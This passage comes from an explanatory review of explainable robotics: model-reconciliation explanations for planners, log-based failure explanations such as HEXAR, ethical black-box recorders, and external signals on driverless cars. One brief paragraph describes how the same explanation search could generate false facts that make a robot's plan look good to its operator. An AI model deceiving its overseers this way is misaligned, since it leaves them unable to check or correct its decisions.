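The researchers showed 89 people transcripts of conversations with the robot. Some read these explanations, while others read either vague replies, such as "The alternative was impossible," or the same content in stilted sentences translated directly from logical formulas. People who read the full explanations gave higher ratings for how well they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also trusted its ability to follow norms more than those who read the stilted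 version did (p = 0.004), but the difference from the vague replies was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Both comparison versions were easy to improve on, and the ratings show only that people felt they understood the robot. The researchers did not test whether people could predict what it would do in another store.

### Correcting the person's map

The search robot's operator might have to ask about each route in turn before the loading bay made sense. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, instead look for the facts the person is missing. Their software has the planner's model and an estimate of the person's model. It searches for a set of corrections to the person's model that would make the chosen plan optimal:

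C(π, M) = C*(M)

Here π is the robot's plan and M is the person's model after the corrections. C(π, M) is the plan's cost in that model, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. Each correction must bring the person's model into line with the planner's. The explanation can therefore leave facts out, but it can't include anything that is false in the planner's model.

On the operator's floor plan, the loading bay takes 12 minutes and the best route takes 5, so the condition fails. The search considers single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, and stops when the condition holds. To save time, it starts with corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the best plan on the current version of the map. The main corridor is the best route at first, so the search adds the rubble there. This raises the corridor's time to 15 minutes and makes the kitchen the best route, at 8.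 Next it adds the collapsed kitchen floor, which leaves the loading bay as the best route. The operator learns that there is rubble in the main corridor and that the kitchen floor has collapsed.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it satisfies the condition above. Listing all five changes would also be complete but would waste the operator's time. The two-fact version is minimally complete, meaning no shorter explanation satisfies the condition. It can leave out the basement, which would be slower than the loading bay even if open. It can also leave out the hole and the flood, because the operator thinks there is no way into the courtyard. A simpler method, which reports only differences that affect actions in the chosen plan, would report nothing here, because the loading bay hasn't changed.

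Now suppose a firefighter tells the operator about the hole in the courtyard wall. The operator's map now has a 6-minute route, and the robot's choice looks wrong again. An explanation is monotonic if it remains complete whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later. The shortest monotonic explanation here has three facts: the rubble, the kitchen floor and the flood. It doesn't have to mention the hole, because the operator won't consider the courtyard unless they hear about the hole, and by then they will already know that the courtyard is flooded.

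To find such an explanation, the software starts from the robot's map and looks for the largest set of facts it can withhold. The plan must remain optimal if the person is missing any or all of those facts. In this case, it can withhold the hole and the basement ceiling. It can't withhold the flood, because a person who knew about the hole but not the flood would expect the robot to cross the courtyard.

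The same method can correct mistaken beliefs about what actions require. For example, a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who doesn't know this will think tucking is a waste of time, and the fact that driving requires a tucked arm is a minimally complete explanation. But if they later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate action for that. To avoid this problem, a monotonic explanation includes the facts that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

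These explanations can be much shorter than the full list of differences. When the researchers introduced ten errors into the person's model of a block-stacking task, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three facts, and the monotonic ones three to five. But in a parcel-delivery task with five errors, almost all of them mattered. The search can be very slow because each additional difference doubles the number of possible models. For one block-stacking problem, the search time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to nearly two hours with ten. An approximate version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks, but it can't guarantee a complete explanation.

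### What people do with corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people, using maps of a building after a disaster. In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and justified 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve of them only had to show that each route was correct and optimal, and they most often marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

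Participants also did things that the algorithm didn't. Some compared the cost of their route with the costs of particular alternatives, which combines a correction to the map with a contrastive explanation. Some left out facts that would be obvious afterwards. For example, nobody needs to be told that a corridor marked as blocked is clear when a robot has just driven through it.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the operator and judged whether each of the robot's routes was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually answered correctly. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal," so a person could have done well by trusting the robot. But on some maps the explanation showed only that the route was workable, and people usually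 recognized that too, which suggests that they were using the information.

Most participants also said their trust in the robot had increased. Every route they saw was workable, so the experiment can't show whether the same explanations would have made them trust a faulty planner.

### Choosing a plan that needs less explaining

A robot can avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the person expects, which researchers call explicable planning. The planner looks for a plan that is close to optimal in the person's model, even if it is a worse plan in the robot's own model. Unlike the predictable motion described earlier, explicable planning concerns the choice of actions, such as which route to take, rather than the path of an arm or a wheel.

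In the 2018 experiment, plans that needed fewer corrections had higher costs. On average, the robot's best plan had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while a compromise plan had a cost of 8.5 and needed one. The plan people expected needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, almost three times that of the best plan. These averages come from different sets of maps, so they give only a rough idea of how much a plan's cost rises for each correction avoided.

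Even when the robot took the optimal route on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged this because it penalized asking for an explanation much less than a wrong answer. Finding the shortest route by eye is also hard. People seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations far more readily. The researchers suggest that a robot could learn how much explanation each person wants.

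For the search robot, the expected plan would be to take the main corridor and clear the rubble. This would take only 3 minutes longer, but the operator would see a 5-minute trip take 15 and would probably ask about the delay instead. The kitchen route isn't available at all. In an emergency, two short sentences about the building are surely better than a slower rescue, but a household robot might reasonably take the long way around a sofa every day if its owner expects it to.

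*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes another option, redesigning the surroundings to make the robot's behavior easier to understand. It also has a chapter on deception. If designers no longer require corrections to agree with the planner's model, the same search can find falsehoods that make a plan look good. The operator in the example would have to check the corridor to tell a false report of rubble from a true one.

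### Uncertain knowledge and changing quantities

The 2017 method treats the estimate of the person's model as exact. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues use a probabilistic estimate instead. They look for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable in the person's model and is unlikely to conflict with what the person already believes.

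Suppose there is a 90% chance that the operator knows about the rubble and a 20% chance that they know about the kitchen floor. If these chances are independent and the operator knows of no other changes, the probability that the loading bay already makes sense to them is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Mentioning the rubble would raise this to only 20%, while mentioning the kitchen floor would raise it to 90%, so that one fact might be enough. Vasileiou and colleagues tested their algorithms on computational benchmarks. Their method still treats the robot's own model as correct.

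Real robots also have to handle quantities that change continuously, such as speed or battery charge. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends both contrastive replanning and model reconciliation to problems that combine such quantities with discrete actions. No algorithm can always determine whether these problems have a plan, so when a planner finds none, as with the kitchen route, the person can't assume that the task is impossible. Sarwar therefore separately analyzes the states that the system can reach within a set limit. This can sometimes prove that no plan exists within that limit.

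To explain why no plan exists, Sarwar's software looks for a small group of requirements that can't all be met, but could be if any one were removed. For example, the search robot might have 40 minutes of battery left but need 12 minutes to travel each way and 20 minutes to search the room, which adds up to 44. The operator can make the task possible by shortening the search, letting the robot stay in the building or changing the battery. The explanation can leave out every other requirement, such as keeping the camera on, because removing those wouldn't make the task possible.

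### When the model is wrong

Estimating what a person believes is difficult. The 2017 paper assumed that the planner had the person's model in the same format as its own, and that the person could work out the best plan from it. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, argue that this is unrealistic for a robot that helps someone at home, because nobody will describe everything they believe about their kitchen.

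One system, for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, uses a person's question as evidence of what they believe. Someone who asks why the arm can't pick up the green cup presumably believes that the robot has detected a green cup and can lift it. The software checks whether it has a record of that kind of object, whether the object is in its current model of the room, and whether the action is available or has an unmet precondition. It gives the first mismatch it finds as the explanation. Contrastive replanning also works without a model of the person, but the person has to know what to ask.

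The problem is more serious if the robot's own model is wrong. Suppose the "rubble" in the corridor is a fallen curtain that the robot could drive over. Replanning would still give a time of 15 minutes, and model reconciliation would still report rubble. The program that checks the new plan would approve it, because it uses the same faulty map. The explanation would accurately describe why the robot chose its plan, even though it was wrong about the building. It could still help an operator who has seen the curtain on camera, who would then know exactly what to correct in the robot's map.

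Besch and colleagues built this kind of correction into their system. If the arm won't open a drawer because the robot's model lists the drawer as open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes the model. If the robot has failed to detect an object, the system may first suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. Users can correct facts about the current scene this way, but teaching the robot a new kind of object or action often takes an expert. The user may also be mistaken about the drawer, which would make the correction wrong.

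Even a correct plan doesn't determine everything the robot does. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) notes that a robot controlled by a planner needs at least two levels, one for planning and another for sensing and quick reactions. The search robot's plan might contain a single action, "drive through the loading bay," estimated to take 12 minutes. A separate controller, possibly a learned one, handles the steering. If it keeps swerving to avoid hanging cables and the trip takes 25 minutes, the planner's explanation of why it chose that route is still accurate, but it doesn't account for the swerving, and the 12-minute estimate it relied on was wrong.

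Some robots have no separate planner. If one learned policy selects every movement, there may be no list of preconditions and costs to constrain or correct, so neither replanning nor model reconciliation will work directly.

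## How does a robot turn its own records into an explanation in words?

A planner's model can show why a robot decided to carry a cup to the living room, but not why the cup broke on the way. To explain the break, software has to use what the robot recorded as it moved. Most robots keep logs, mainly for their engineers, of sensor readings, motor commands and short messages from each program about what it is doing.

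Suppose a household robot is carrying a cup of coffee when the cup slips out of its gripper. Its owner hears the crash and asks what happened. These are the relevant lines from a log that has thousands:

| Time | Program | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:09 | Gripper | Closed on the cup with a force of 8 newtons |
| 10:14:11 | Planner | "Pick up cup" succeeded |
| 10:14:20 | Navigation | Turned sharply to avoid a chair |
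| 10:14:21 | Gripper | Fingers fully closed, nothing between them |
| 10:14:30 | Planner | "Deliver cup" failed |

### From the slip to the sentence

Some information is lost when the robot records the event. This robot has no moisture sensor, so the log won't show whether the cup was wet. The gripper also stores only one reading per second, and a cup that falls from 80 centimeters hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. The log therefore can't show whether the cup slid out gradually or came loose in one jerk.

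The software must then pick out the few lines that matter. If it keeps only error messages, it will discard the turn and the grip force, because both looked normal at the time. In *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) condense camera images, sound and the robot's state into a summary with several levels of detail. Their software checks whether each step of the plan achieved its purpose. If a step failed, it looks for a problem in how the robot carried out the plan. If every step succeeded, it looks for a problem in the plan itself. Sound would help with the cup, since the camera may have been pointing elsewhere. But the planner marked "pick up cup" as a success even though the grip may have been too weak, so software that relies on this message could start its search too late in the records.

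The cup slipped after the turn, which suggests that the turn caused the slip but doesn't prove it. Accident investigators test for a cause by asking whether the second event would have happened without the first. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends applying this test to each link in the chain of events that led to an accident. The robot's log covers only one attempt, so it isn't enough on its own to show whether the cup would have slipped without the turn.

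Simulation can supply attempts that the robot's own records lack. *Why did I fail?* (2022) describes a method that learns from simulated runs which settings affect success, then searches for the smallest change to the actual settings that would have led to success. If a robot dropped a cup while turning, the method might find that a grip of 10 newtons would have held it. That figure could be wrong if the simulated cups were all dry and the real one was wet. A slower turn might also have saved the cup, so "I held it too loosely" and "I turned too fast" could both be correct explanations.

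*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) found that non-experts were better at identifying a fault and its solution when the explanation described both the surroundings and the steps that had already worked. The robot that dropped the cup might say, "I picked up the cup and set off for the living room, but lost my grip when I turned to avoid a chair." Even this explanation could mislead listeners, because "when" suggests that the turn caused the drop.

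### Four ways to produce the sentence

The oldest approach is to write a sentence in advance and leave gaps for the robot to fill. In *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues (2020) define types of failure, each with a template that the robot fills from its action scripts and stored beliefs. The template for a lost object might produce "I stopped delivering the cup because my gripper was empty." If the program contains a rule to stop when the gripper is empty, that sentence correctly states why the robot stopped. It doesn't explain why the gripper was empty, and a template can't include the chair unless an engineer foresaw that turns might matter.

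*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents software that describes what a policy does in general rather than explaining a single event. The software observes real or simulated runs and records which action the robot takes in each state. Engineers provide yes-or-no tests, each paired with a phrase such as "holding a cup" or "person nearby." To answer "When do you slow down?", the software collects the states in which the robot slowed down and finds a combination of phrases that fits them. It can also answer questions about why the robot didn't do something, according to the review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020).

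In the cup example, the answer might be "I slow down when I am holding a cup and a person is nearby." The owner could infer that the robot doesn't slow down for chairs. Hayes and Shah showed that the method works for handwritten rules and for policies learned by trial and error, including neural networks. But the method finds only the conditions that accompany an action. If everyone in the recorded runs stood in a dark hallway, the robot might be slowing down because of the darkness, but the answer would still mention people.

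Since then, most systems that answer questions about a whole robot have used language models. A language model can read the log and connect the turn with the slip even if no engineer anticipated that combination. It can also make up details that aren't in the log, such as that the cup was wet. The model is usually separate from the software that moved the arm, so it has to infer the cause from the log, as an engineer would.

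A neural network can also learn to give the reasons a person would give. For *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The researchers turned these remarks into rules for generating sentences, then trained a network on the generated sentences. Given a game situation and a move, the network produced the kind of sentence the rules called for between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the game map. These figures measure how well the network imitated the sentences, not whether its sentences explained why a game-playing program had made the move.

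The researchers showed 53 adults three robots that behaved identically. One gave human-like reasons, one announced its actions, and one displayed numbers. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the reasons than with the announcements or the numbers.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, collected more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players and trained two versions of the network, one that received only the seven-by-seven area of squares around the frog and one that received the whole board. Of the 65 people who compared the two, 48 said the whole-board explanations gave them more confidence in the game-playing agent, and 15 chose the others. If a companion robot had made a mistake, 46 would want it to explain in the whole-board style and 17 in the other. But the researchers had found that a program could learn to play well with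 only a limited view, so the explanations people preferred could mention cars and logs that such a program would never have detected.

The moves in that study came from human players, so the ratings don't measure whether the network could explain a machine's decisions. The network received the state of the game and the latest move, but not the calculation behind the move, so two programs that made the same move for different reasons would get the same explanation. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales "don't literally expose the inner workings" of a system. General-purpose language models can now write such rationales without special recordings of people thinking aloud, which makes the rationales much easier to add to a robot.

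| Method | What it works from | Access to the actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Values stored by the robot's programs | Direct, but only for conditions that the programs check |
| Policy summary | Situations and the actions taken in them | Indirect, through conditions that accompany an action |
| Language model reading logs | Recorded events and messages | Only if the log contains the cause or enough evidence to infer it |
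| Imitated human reasons | The situation, the action and human examples | None |

### HEXAR: choosing the right explainer

A robot's log mixes messages from many programs, and one method of explanation may not suit them all. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) give each program its own explainer and add a selector that chooses which one answers. They built the system for TIAGo, a wheeled home robot, without changing its existing programs.

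When someone asks a question, the selector first checks the robot's latest plan. If the plan is invalid, it chooses the explainer for the planner. If the robot failed while using a skill, such as navigation, it chooses the explainer for that skill. If nothing has failed, a language model chooses an explainer based on the question. The selector then gives the chosen explainer the task, the steps of the plan, whether each step succeeded, and the time period to examine. The explainer uses this information and its own records to write the answer.

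The five explainers work differently:

- For the planner, a language model reads the person's instruction, the plan, any errors and the status of each step.
- For navigation, a language model reads the logs after a filter has removed repetitive and irrelevant messages. It also receives a list of possible problems and how they appear in the logs.
- For speech, a template reports the one failure it covers, which is running out of time before the robot finishes a sentence.
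- For asking a person to help, the software builds a causal model of the skill and looks for a change that would have led to success. It adapts the method in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), and a language model then makes the wording more natural.
- For recommending a pizza, a method called LIME estimates which available ingredient influenced the choice most.

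The researchers created 20 situations that might need explaining. For example, they blocked the robot's path, gave it a faulty plan, or left it plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. They ran each situation with three versions of the instruction and asked three questions about each run, ranging from "What happened?" to questions about a particular problem. This produced 180 answers from HEXAR and 180 from each of two alternatives. In one alternative, a single language model read all the information. In the other, all five explainers answered every question, and a language model merged their answers.

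| | HEXAR | Single language model | All five explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Gave the true cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 seconds | 7.86 seconds | 10.05 seconds |

Using all five explainers usually produced the true cause, but often with a false one beside it. When the robot couldn't move because it was charging, the merged answer gave that reason but added that the plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen, though nothing was wrong with the plan. Most of the false statements in the merged answers came from the planner's explainer, which found faults in plans that had none. A listener who hears two reasons can't tell which is real and might spend time fixing the wrong one.

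The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. In the other case, the robot failed to deliver a book because its plan had left out the trip to the living room. When the robot was asked why it hadn't gone there, the selector chose the navigation explainer, so the robot replied that it didn't have enough information, which was unhelpful but not misleading.

Three of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They disagreed on only about 1% of the ratings, so the scoring was probably consistent. The 180 answers covered only 20 situations, so they provide less evidence than answers about 180 separate failures would. All the systems used Phi-4, a small language model that can run on a consumer graphics card. A much more capable model might make fewer mistakes when it reads all the logs at once, but the researchers haven't tested this.

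The situations also suited HEXAR's design, because each had a main cause that the researchers could assign to a single program. The dropped cup is a harder case because the gripper reported the failure. A selector like this one would therefore choose the gripper's explainer, which might not have the navigation records that show the turn. HEXAR's general design allows several explainers to contribute, but someone would have to find a way to combine their answers without carrying over their errors.

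### Templates or generated text?

Templates and language models can work from the same records. Love and colleagues describe an earlier system by LeMasurier and colleagues that can use either one to explain a robot's failures. The system gets its information from a behavior tree, a branching program that sets out the sequences of actions the robot can take. Choosing between a template and a language model then mainly affects the wording and the risk of adding something false.

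HEXAR's results suggest that templates matter less than one might expect when the failure is simple. On the speech timeout, the single language model did about as well as HEXAR's template, though this was only one situation with nine answers per system. The language model had much more trouble explaining why the robot had failed to get help from a person, which was the problem in eight of the 20 situations. The robot might have failed to detect anyone, detected someone too far away, or found its way to them blocked. HEXAR's causal model was better at telling these causes apart. HEXAR also used a language model to polish the sentence, so its advantage came from working out the cause.

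This is a good reason to separate finding the cause from writing about it. If a causal model has established that the cup fell because the grip was too weak, the language model only needs to turn that finding into a sentence, though it can still add a false detail.

### Checking the explanation against the log

Researchers usually check generated explanations by comparing them with an expert's. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), models used sensor data, the task and the actions taken to infer why robots had failed, such as why one dropped a pot. The study scored each answer on how similar its text was to an expert's explanation and on whether a language model judged that the two agreed. Text similarity is a weak test because "the grip was too loose" and "the grip was too tight" share most of their words but call for opposite repairs.

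The study also found that models given extra training on particular tasks and camera views invented explanations in unfamiliar environments. General-purpose models performed better there. A robot maker that tests its explainer only in its own laboratory could easily miss this problem.

No expert is available at home to supply the right answer, but software can check parts of an explanation against the log. In the charging example, checking the claim about the kitchen against the recorded plan could have exposed the error. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) takes a related approach, tying a language model's explanations to an ontology, a formal description of the things in a robot's world and how they relate.

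In the cup example, software could confirm that the robot turned at 10:14:20 and that the gripper was empty a second later. It couldn't confirm that the turn caused the slip, because that claim goes beyond the recorded events. It also couldn't confirm or rule out that the cup was wet. The safest course would be to report the two events, describe the turn as a possible cause and leave out the moisture.

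### A flight recorder for robots

Engineers set up ordinary logs for their own use, and these logs may not contain what an accident investigator needs. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state.

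In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted a standard for a robot's data recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. Each entry has a date, a time and a code for detecting corrupted data. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones.

How far back a robot's records go can determine which explanation they support. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. If the cup-carrying robot kept only 30 seconds and stopped recording at 10:14:45, its records would include the turn and the empty gripper but not the grip force from 10:14:09, so an investigator would probably blame the turn.

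The draft standard includes fields for sensor readings, motor commands, and the robot's decision and the reason for it, but all of these are optional. A manufacturer could follow the standard and still record almost nothing that would explain an accident. The draft was meant to invite comments, and its flexibility makes sense for robots with very different sensors, but a regulator would need to specify the minimum that each type of robot must record.

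Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could also use the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" They point out that this would break their own rule, because the robot's control system would have to read data back from the recorder. A designer could avoid this by giving a copy of the data to a separate program that can answer questions but can't move the robot.

A staged accident in Bristol in February 2024 showed how much a single missing measurement can matter. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out a day at a warehouse where a worker called Paul wore a powered exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps its user lift things. Paul got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Later, a box fell on Paul while he was working alone. Two volunteer investigators, who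 hadn't seen the script, interviewed the people involved and examined data from a recorder that stored 12 values once per second, including the position and temperature of each elbow.

The investigators couldn't establish whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested he hadn't, but a fault had stopped it from capturing his muscle signals, so they had little confidence in that conclusion. They were much surer about the falling box. Every value had dropped to zero at that moment, which indicated a complete loss of power and fitted Paul's account that the exoskeleton had stopped responding properly. The organizers had in fact scripted the power cut. Among other changes, the investigators recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

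Love and colleagues recommend continuously recording key events from a robot's sensors, movements and decisions, because nobody can predict every measurement an explanation will need. Decisions are the hardest of these to record when they come from a learned policy, because there is no written rule to cite. The recorder can store the camera images, the motor commands and even the neural network's internal numbers, but these records don't include a stated reason. Some newer networks write out their reasoning before they act. That text is easy to record, but the recording alone doesn't show that the reasoning produced the action.

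## What do signals from robots and driverless cars tell bystanders, and when do they mislead?

Logs and recorded reasoning don't help someone at the curb as a driverless car approaches. Unlike an operator, a bystander usually has no training, little time and no way to ask the machine a question. A pedestrian can at least look to a human driver for a nod or a wave.

Engineers have tried to replace these cues with external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, screens, projectors or loudspeakers that give information to people outside the vehicle. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications about eHMIs. Lights were the most common design (163 publications), followed by screens (153). Fewer publications covered animated eyes and other human-like features (47), sounds (44), or images projected onto the road,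 such as a crosswalk or the vehicle's path (37).

### States, intentions and instructions

The same light or screen can carry different kinds of message, and each can mislead people even when it is correct.

| Kind of message | Example | How a correct message can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| State | A turquoise light that means "automated" | Someone may assume that automated cars always stop |
| Intention | A pulsing light band that means "stopping" | The car may be stopping for somebody else |
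| Instruction | The word "walk" | Another car may be coming in the next lane |

Pedestrians in some experiments preferred vehicles that told them what to do, but Tran and colleagues found broad agreement among earlier reviews that vehicles should show their state and intention instead. An instruction such as "walk" is visible to everyone nearby, including a child on the far side of the road with traffic still moving in front of them. "Stopping" is true for everyone who sees it, and each person can then judge whether it is safe to cross.

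Text is fairly clear to anyone who can read the language. A light band doesn't depend on language, but its meaning is arbitrary, so people have to learn it.

### When the signal is wrong

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when a car signals that it is stopping and then doesn't stop. Sixty people each faced 50 approaching cars in a room-sized simulator where they could walk freely. The cars came around a corner at 48 km/h. The researchers told participants beforehand that a bright, pulsing light band meant the car was going to yield, and that a car with the light off might yield or keep going. For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others one second after.

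The light was always right for the first 36 trials. In the 37th, it came on when the car was 38 meters away, but the car didn't slow down. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. The researchers had excluded the other seven participants for repeatedly walking in front of cars that weren't stopping. The light was clearly the cause, because each of the 53 had already met 12 cars that kept going with the light off, and only four people had ever been on the road as one passed.

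At 48 km/h, a car covers 38 meters in 2.8 seconds. The road was 4.19 meters wide, which takes about 3 seconds to cross at a normal walking pace. Someone who stepped off the curb as soon as the light came on would still have been on the road when the car arrived.

The light showed the car's intention, which is the kind of message that reviews recommend, so following that advice doesn't prevent the problem. The same thing could happen without a malfunction. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a real car might light up because it is stopping for someone else farther down the road. The signal would be accurate, but a pedestrian who thought it was meant for them could still walk in front of the car.

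After 12 more normal trials, the light gave a false signal again. This time nobody in the early-light group was on the road, but five of the 25 people in the late-light group were (p = 0.019). The researchers, who had expected the opposite, suggest that people who saw the light early had learned to use the extra time to check whether the car was really slowing. The result depends on five people and needs repeating, but designers shouldn't assume that waiting until the car brakes makes the signal safer.

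Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, reported a less alarming result. In virtual reality, 18 people each met a car 12 times. A green walking figure on the front meant the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant it wouldn't. For nine of the people, the display was wrong once, on the ninth encounter. About half of them saw the green figure on a car that kept going, and the rest saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped.

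All nine people waited. The people who saw the yellow hand stayed put even though the car had stopped, so they gave the display more weight than the car's motion. Those who saw the green figure must have noticed that the car wasn't slowing. Any sign of danger, from the display or the motion, seems to have been enough to keep people on the sidewalk.

This is consistent with the simulator study, because only four or five people saw the dangerous kind of error. If 36% of pedestrians would step out, there is an 11% to 17% chance that nobody in a group that small would. The car was also slower, at 30 km/h, and participants had less time to get used to a reliable display.

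Average ratings of trust and safety dropped on the faulty trial and recovered on the next one. The published significance test compares the groups' ratings over the whole experiment, so it doesn't show whether this drop was significant. The group that saw the error gave higher ratings overall. More worryingly, seven of the nine people who saw the error later reported that the car had behaved as they expected, and people can't learn from an error they don't notice.

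Repeated errors have a clearer effect on trust. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed videos of a car in a parking lot to 19 people aged 18 to 40 and 17 people aged 65 or over. A steady light in the windshield meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would yield. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 out of 7 after 18 correct signals, then fell to 4.04 after another 18, of which six were wrong.

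Older participants trusted the signals more than younger ones throughout (an average of 5.17, against 4.29). Their ratings of the signals' usefulness fell significantly less than younger participants' ratings, but the fall in their trust was not significantly smaller. Hensch and colleagues see a tendency among older people to rely too much on the signals, which would be dangerous for people who may need longer to react. But participants only gave ratings and pressed a key to show when they would no longer cross, so the study can't show that older people would be more likely to step in front of a car.

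### Evidence that signals help

When the light in the simulator worked, people crossed sooner, trusted the car more and felt less at risk. Other studies have found similar benefits, including for people who aren't on foot. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people take the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality. In some trials, the automated car had a light band on all four sides that pulsed when the car yielded. The researchers didn't tell participants what the light meant.

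With the light, average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5, and perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3. Participants also found the task less mentally demanding. These benefits appeared for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, which suggests that one design could serve different road users. The effects on behavior were less consistent. With the light, drivers entered the intersection 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later, and the light did not significantly affect when pedestrians stepped into the road.

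A projected path gives more detail than a light band. It can also show where a vehicle is going without the detours that legible motion requires. Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, tested projected paths in a virtual version of a campus area where people and small vehicles mix. Each vehicle projected its expected path for the next three seconds, which was about 8 meters at its top speed of 10 km/h. When several vehicles were present, the 18 participants felt safer, trusted the vehicles more and reported a lower workload with projected paths than without them.

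The paths were less helpful when several vehicles changed their motion at once. Seven people had trouble telling that a vehicle was slowing or stopping, and many suggested adding a sound for this. Eight felt that pedestrians should have priority and that the projected paths intruded on their space, so people can take a path as a claim to the ground as well as a sign of where the vehicle will go.

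Neither study included false signals. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, the automated car always yielded, so participants were right to trust it more. Researchers can't measure whether people trust a signal too much if the signal is always right. Tran and colleagues counted only 14 publications that dealt with malfunctions, misleading signals or overtrust.

### Is the vehicle's motion enough?

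Tran and colleagues, drawing on a review by de Winter and Dodou, summarize skeptics' argument that vehicles hardly need these signals. Pedestrians already judge cars mainly by how they move, so they lose little information when the driver is removed. In trials where a hidden driver made an ordinary car look driverless, people read its motion in much the same way as when they could see a driver. Adding a signal could distract pedestrians from that motion, and they would have to learn a different signal for every manufacturer.

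The simulator study partly supports the skeptics. In early tests, some people overlooked the light band, so the researchers made it brighter. But a bright signal can lead people to ignore that the car isn't slowing.

Supporters of signals reply that motion can be unclear when people most need to understand it. A car that begins to slow may be yielding, approaching cautiously or reacting to something else. At parking-lot speeds, people may not notice that it is slowing at all. Signals can also give information that motion can't, such as a warning to cyclists that a door is about to open.

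The case against signals seems strongest for a fast car on an ordinary road, where braking is easy to see and a false signal could kill someone. It is weaker in slow, crowded places with no clear right of way. Much of the evidence for signals comes from virtual reality studies, and Tran and colleagues note that tests with physical vehicles have given more mixed results. They argue that researchers should ask when vehicles need signals, for whom and in what form, instead of whether vehicles need them in general.

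### What companies have put on the street

Companies use different signals to communicate with people around their vehicles. Tran and colleagues report that Baidu and Pony.ai in China rely mainly on their cars' motion. Waymo introduced a roof light dome in 2020 to help riders find their car. By 2023, the dome could also show that a pedestrian was crossing or warn cyclists about an opening door. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. Coco's delivery robots have lights, flags and operating sounds, while Kiwibot's and Serve's have more expressive features such as eyes.

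Tran and colleagues conclude that researchers are converging on simple visual cues that make a vehicle's intention clear. Researchers still disagree about whether vehicles need these cues and how to provide them. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) notes that none of the many proposals has become a standard. Tran and colleagues suggest requiring a small set of basic signals everywhere and letting manufacturers add others for particular places or users.

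The few national rules written for automated vehicles mostly concern lights that show whether a car is driving itself. Singapore, for example, requires these lights, but they don't show pedestrians whether the car will stop. More general vehicle rules limit other kinds of signals. One United Nations regulation allows vehicles to project symbols only in white, which appears to rule out the cyan paths that Yue and colleagues tested.

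### Showing that the machine is unsure

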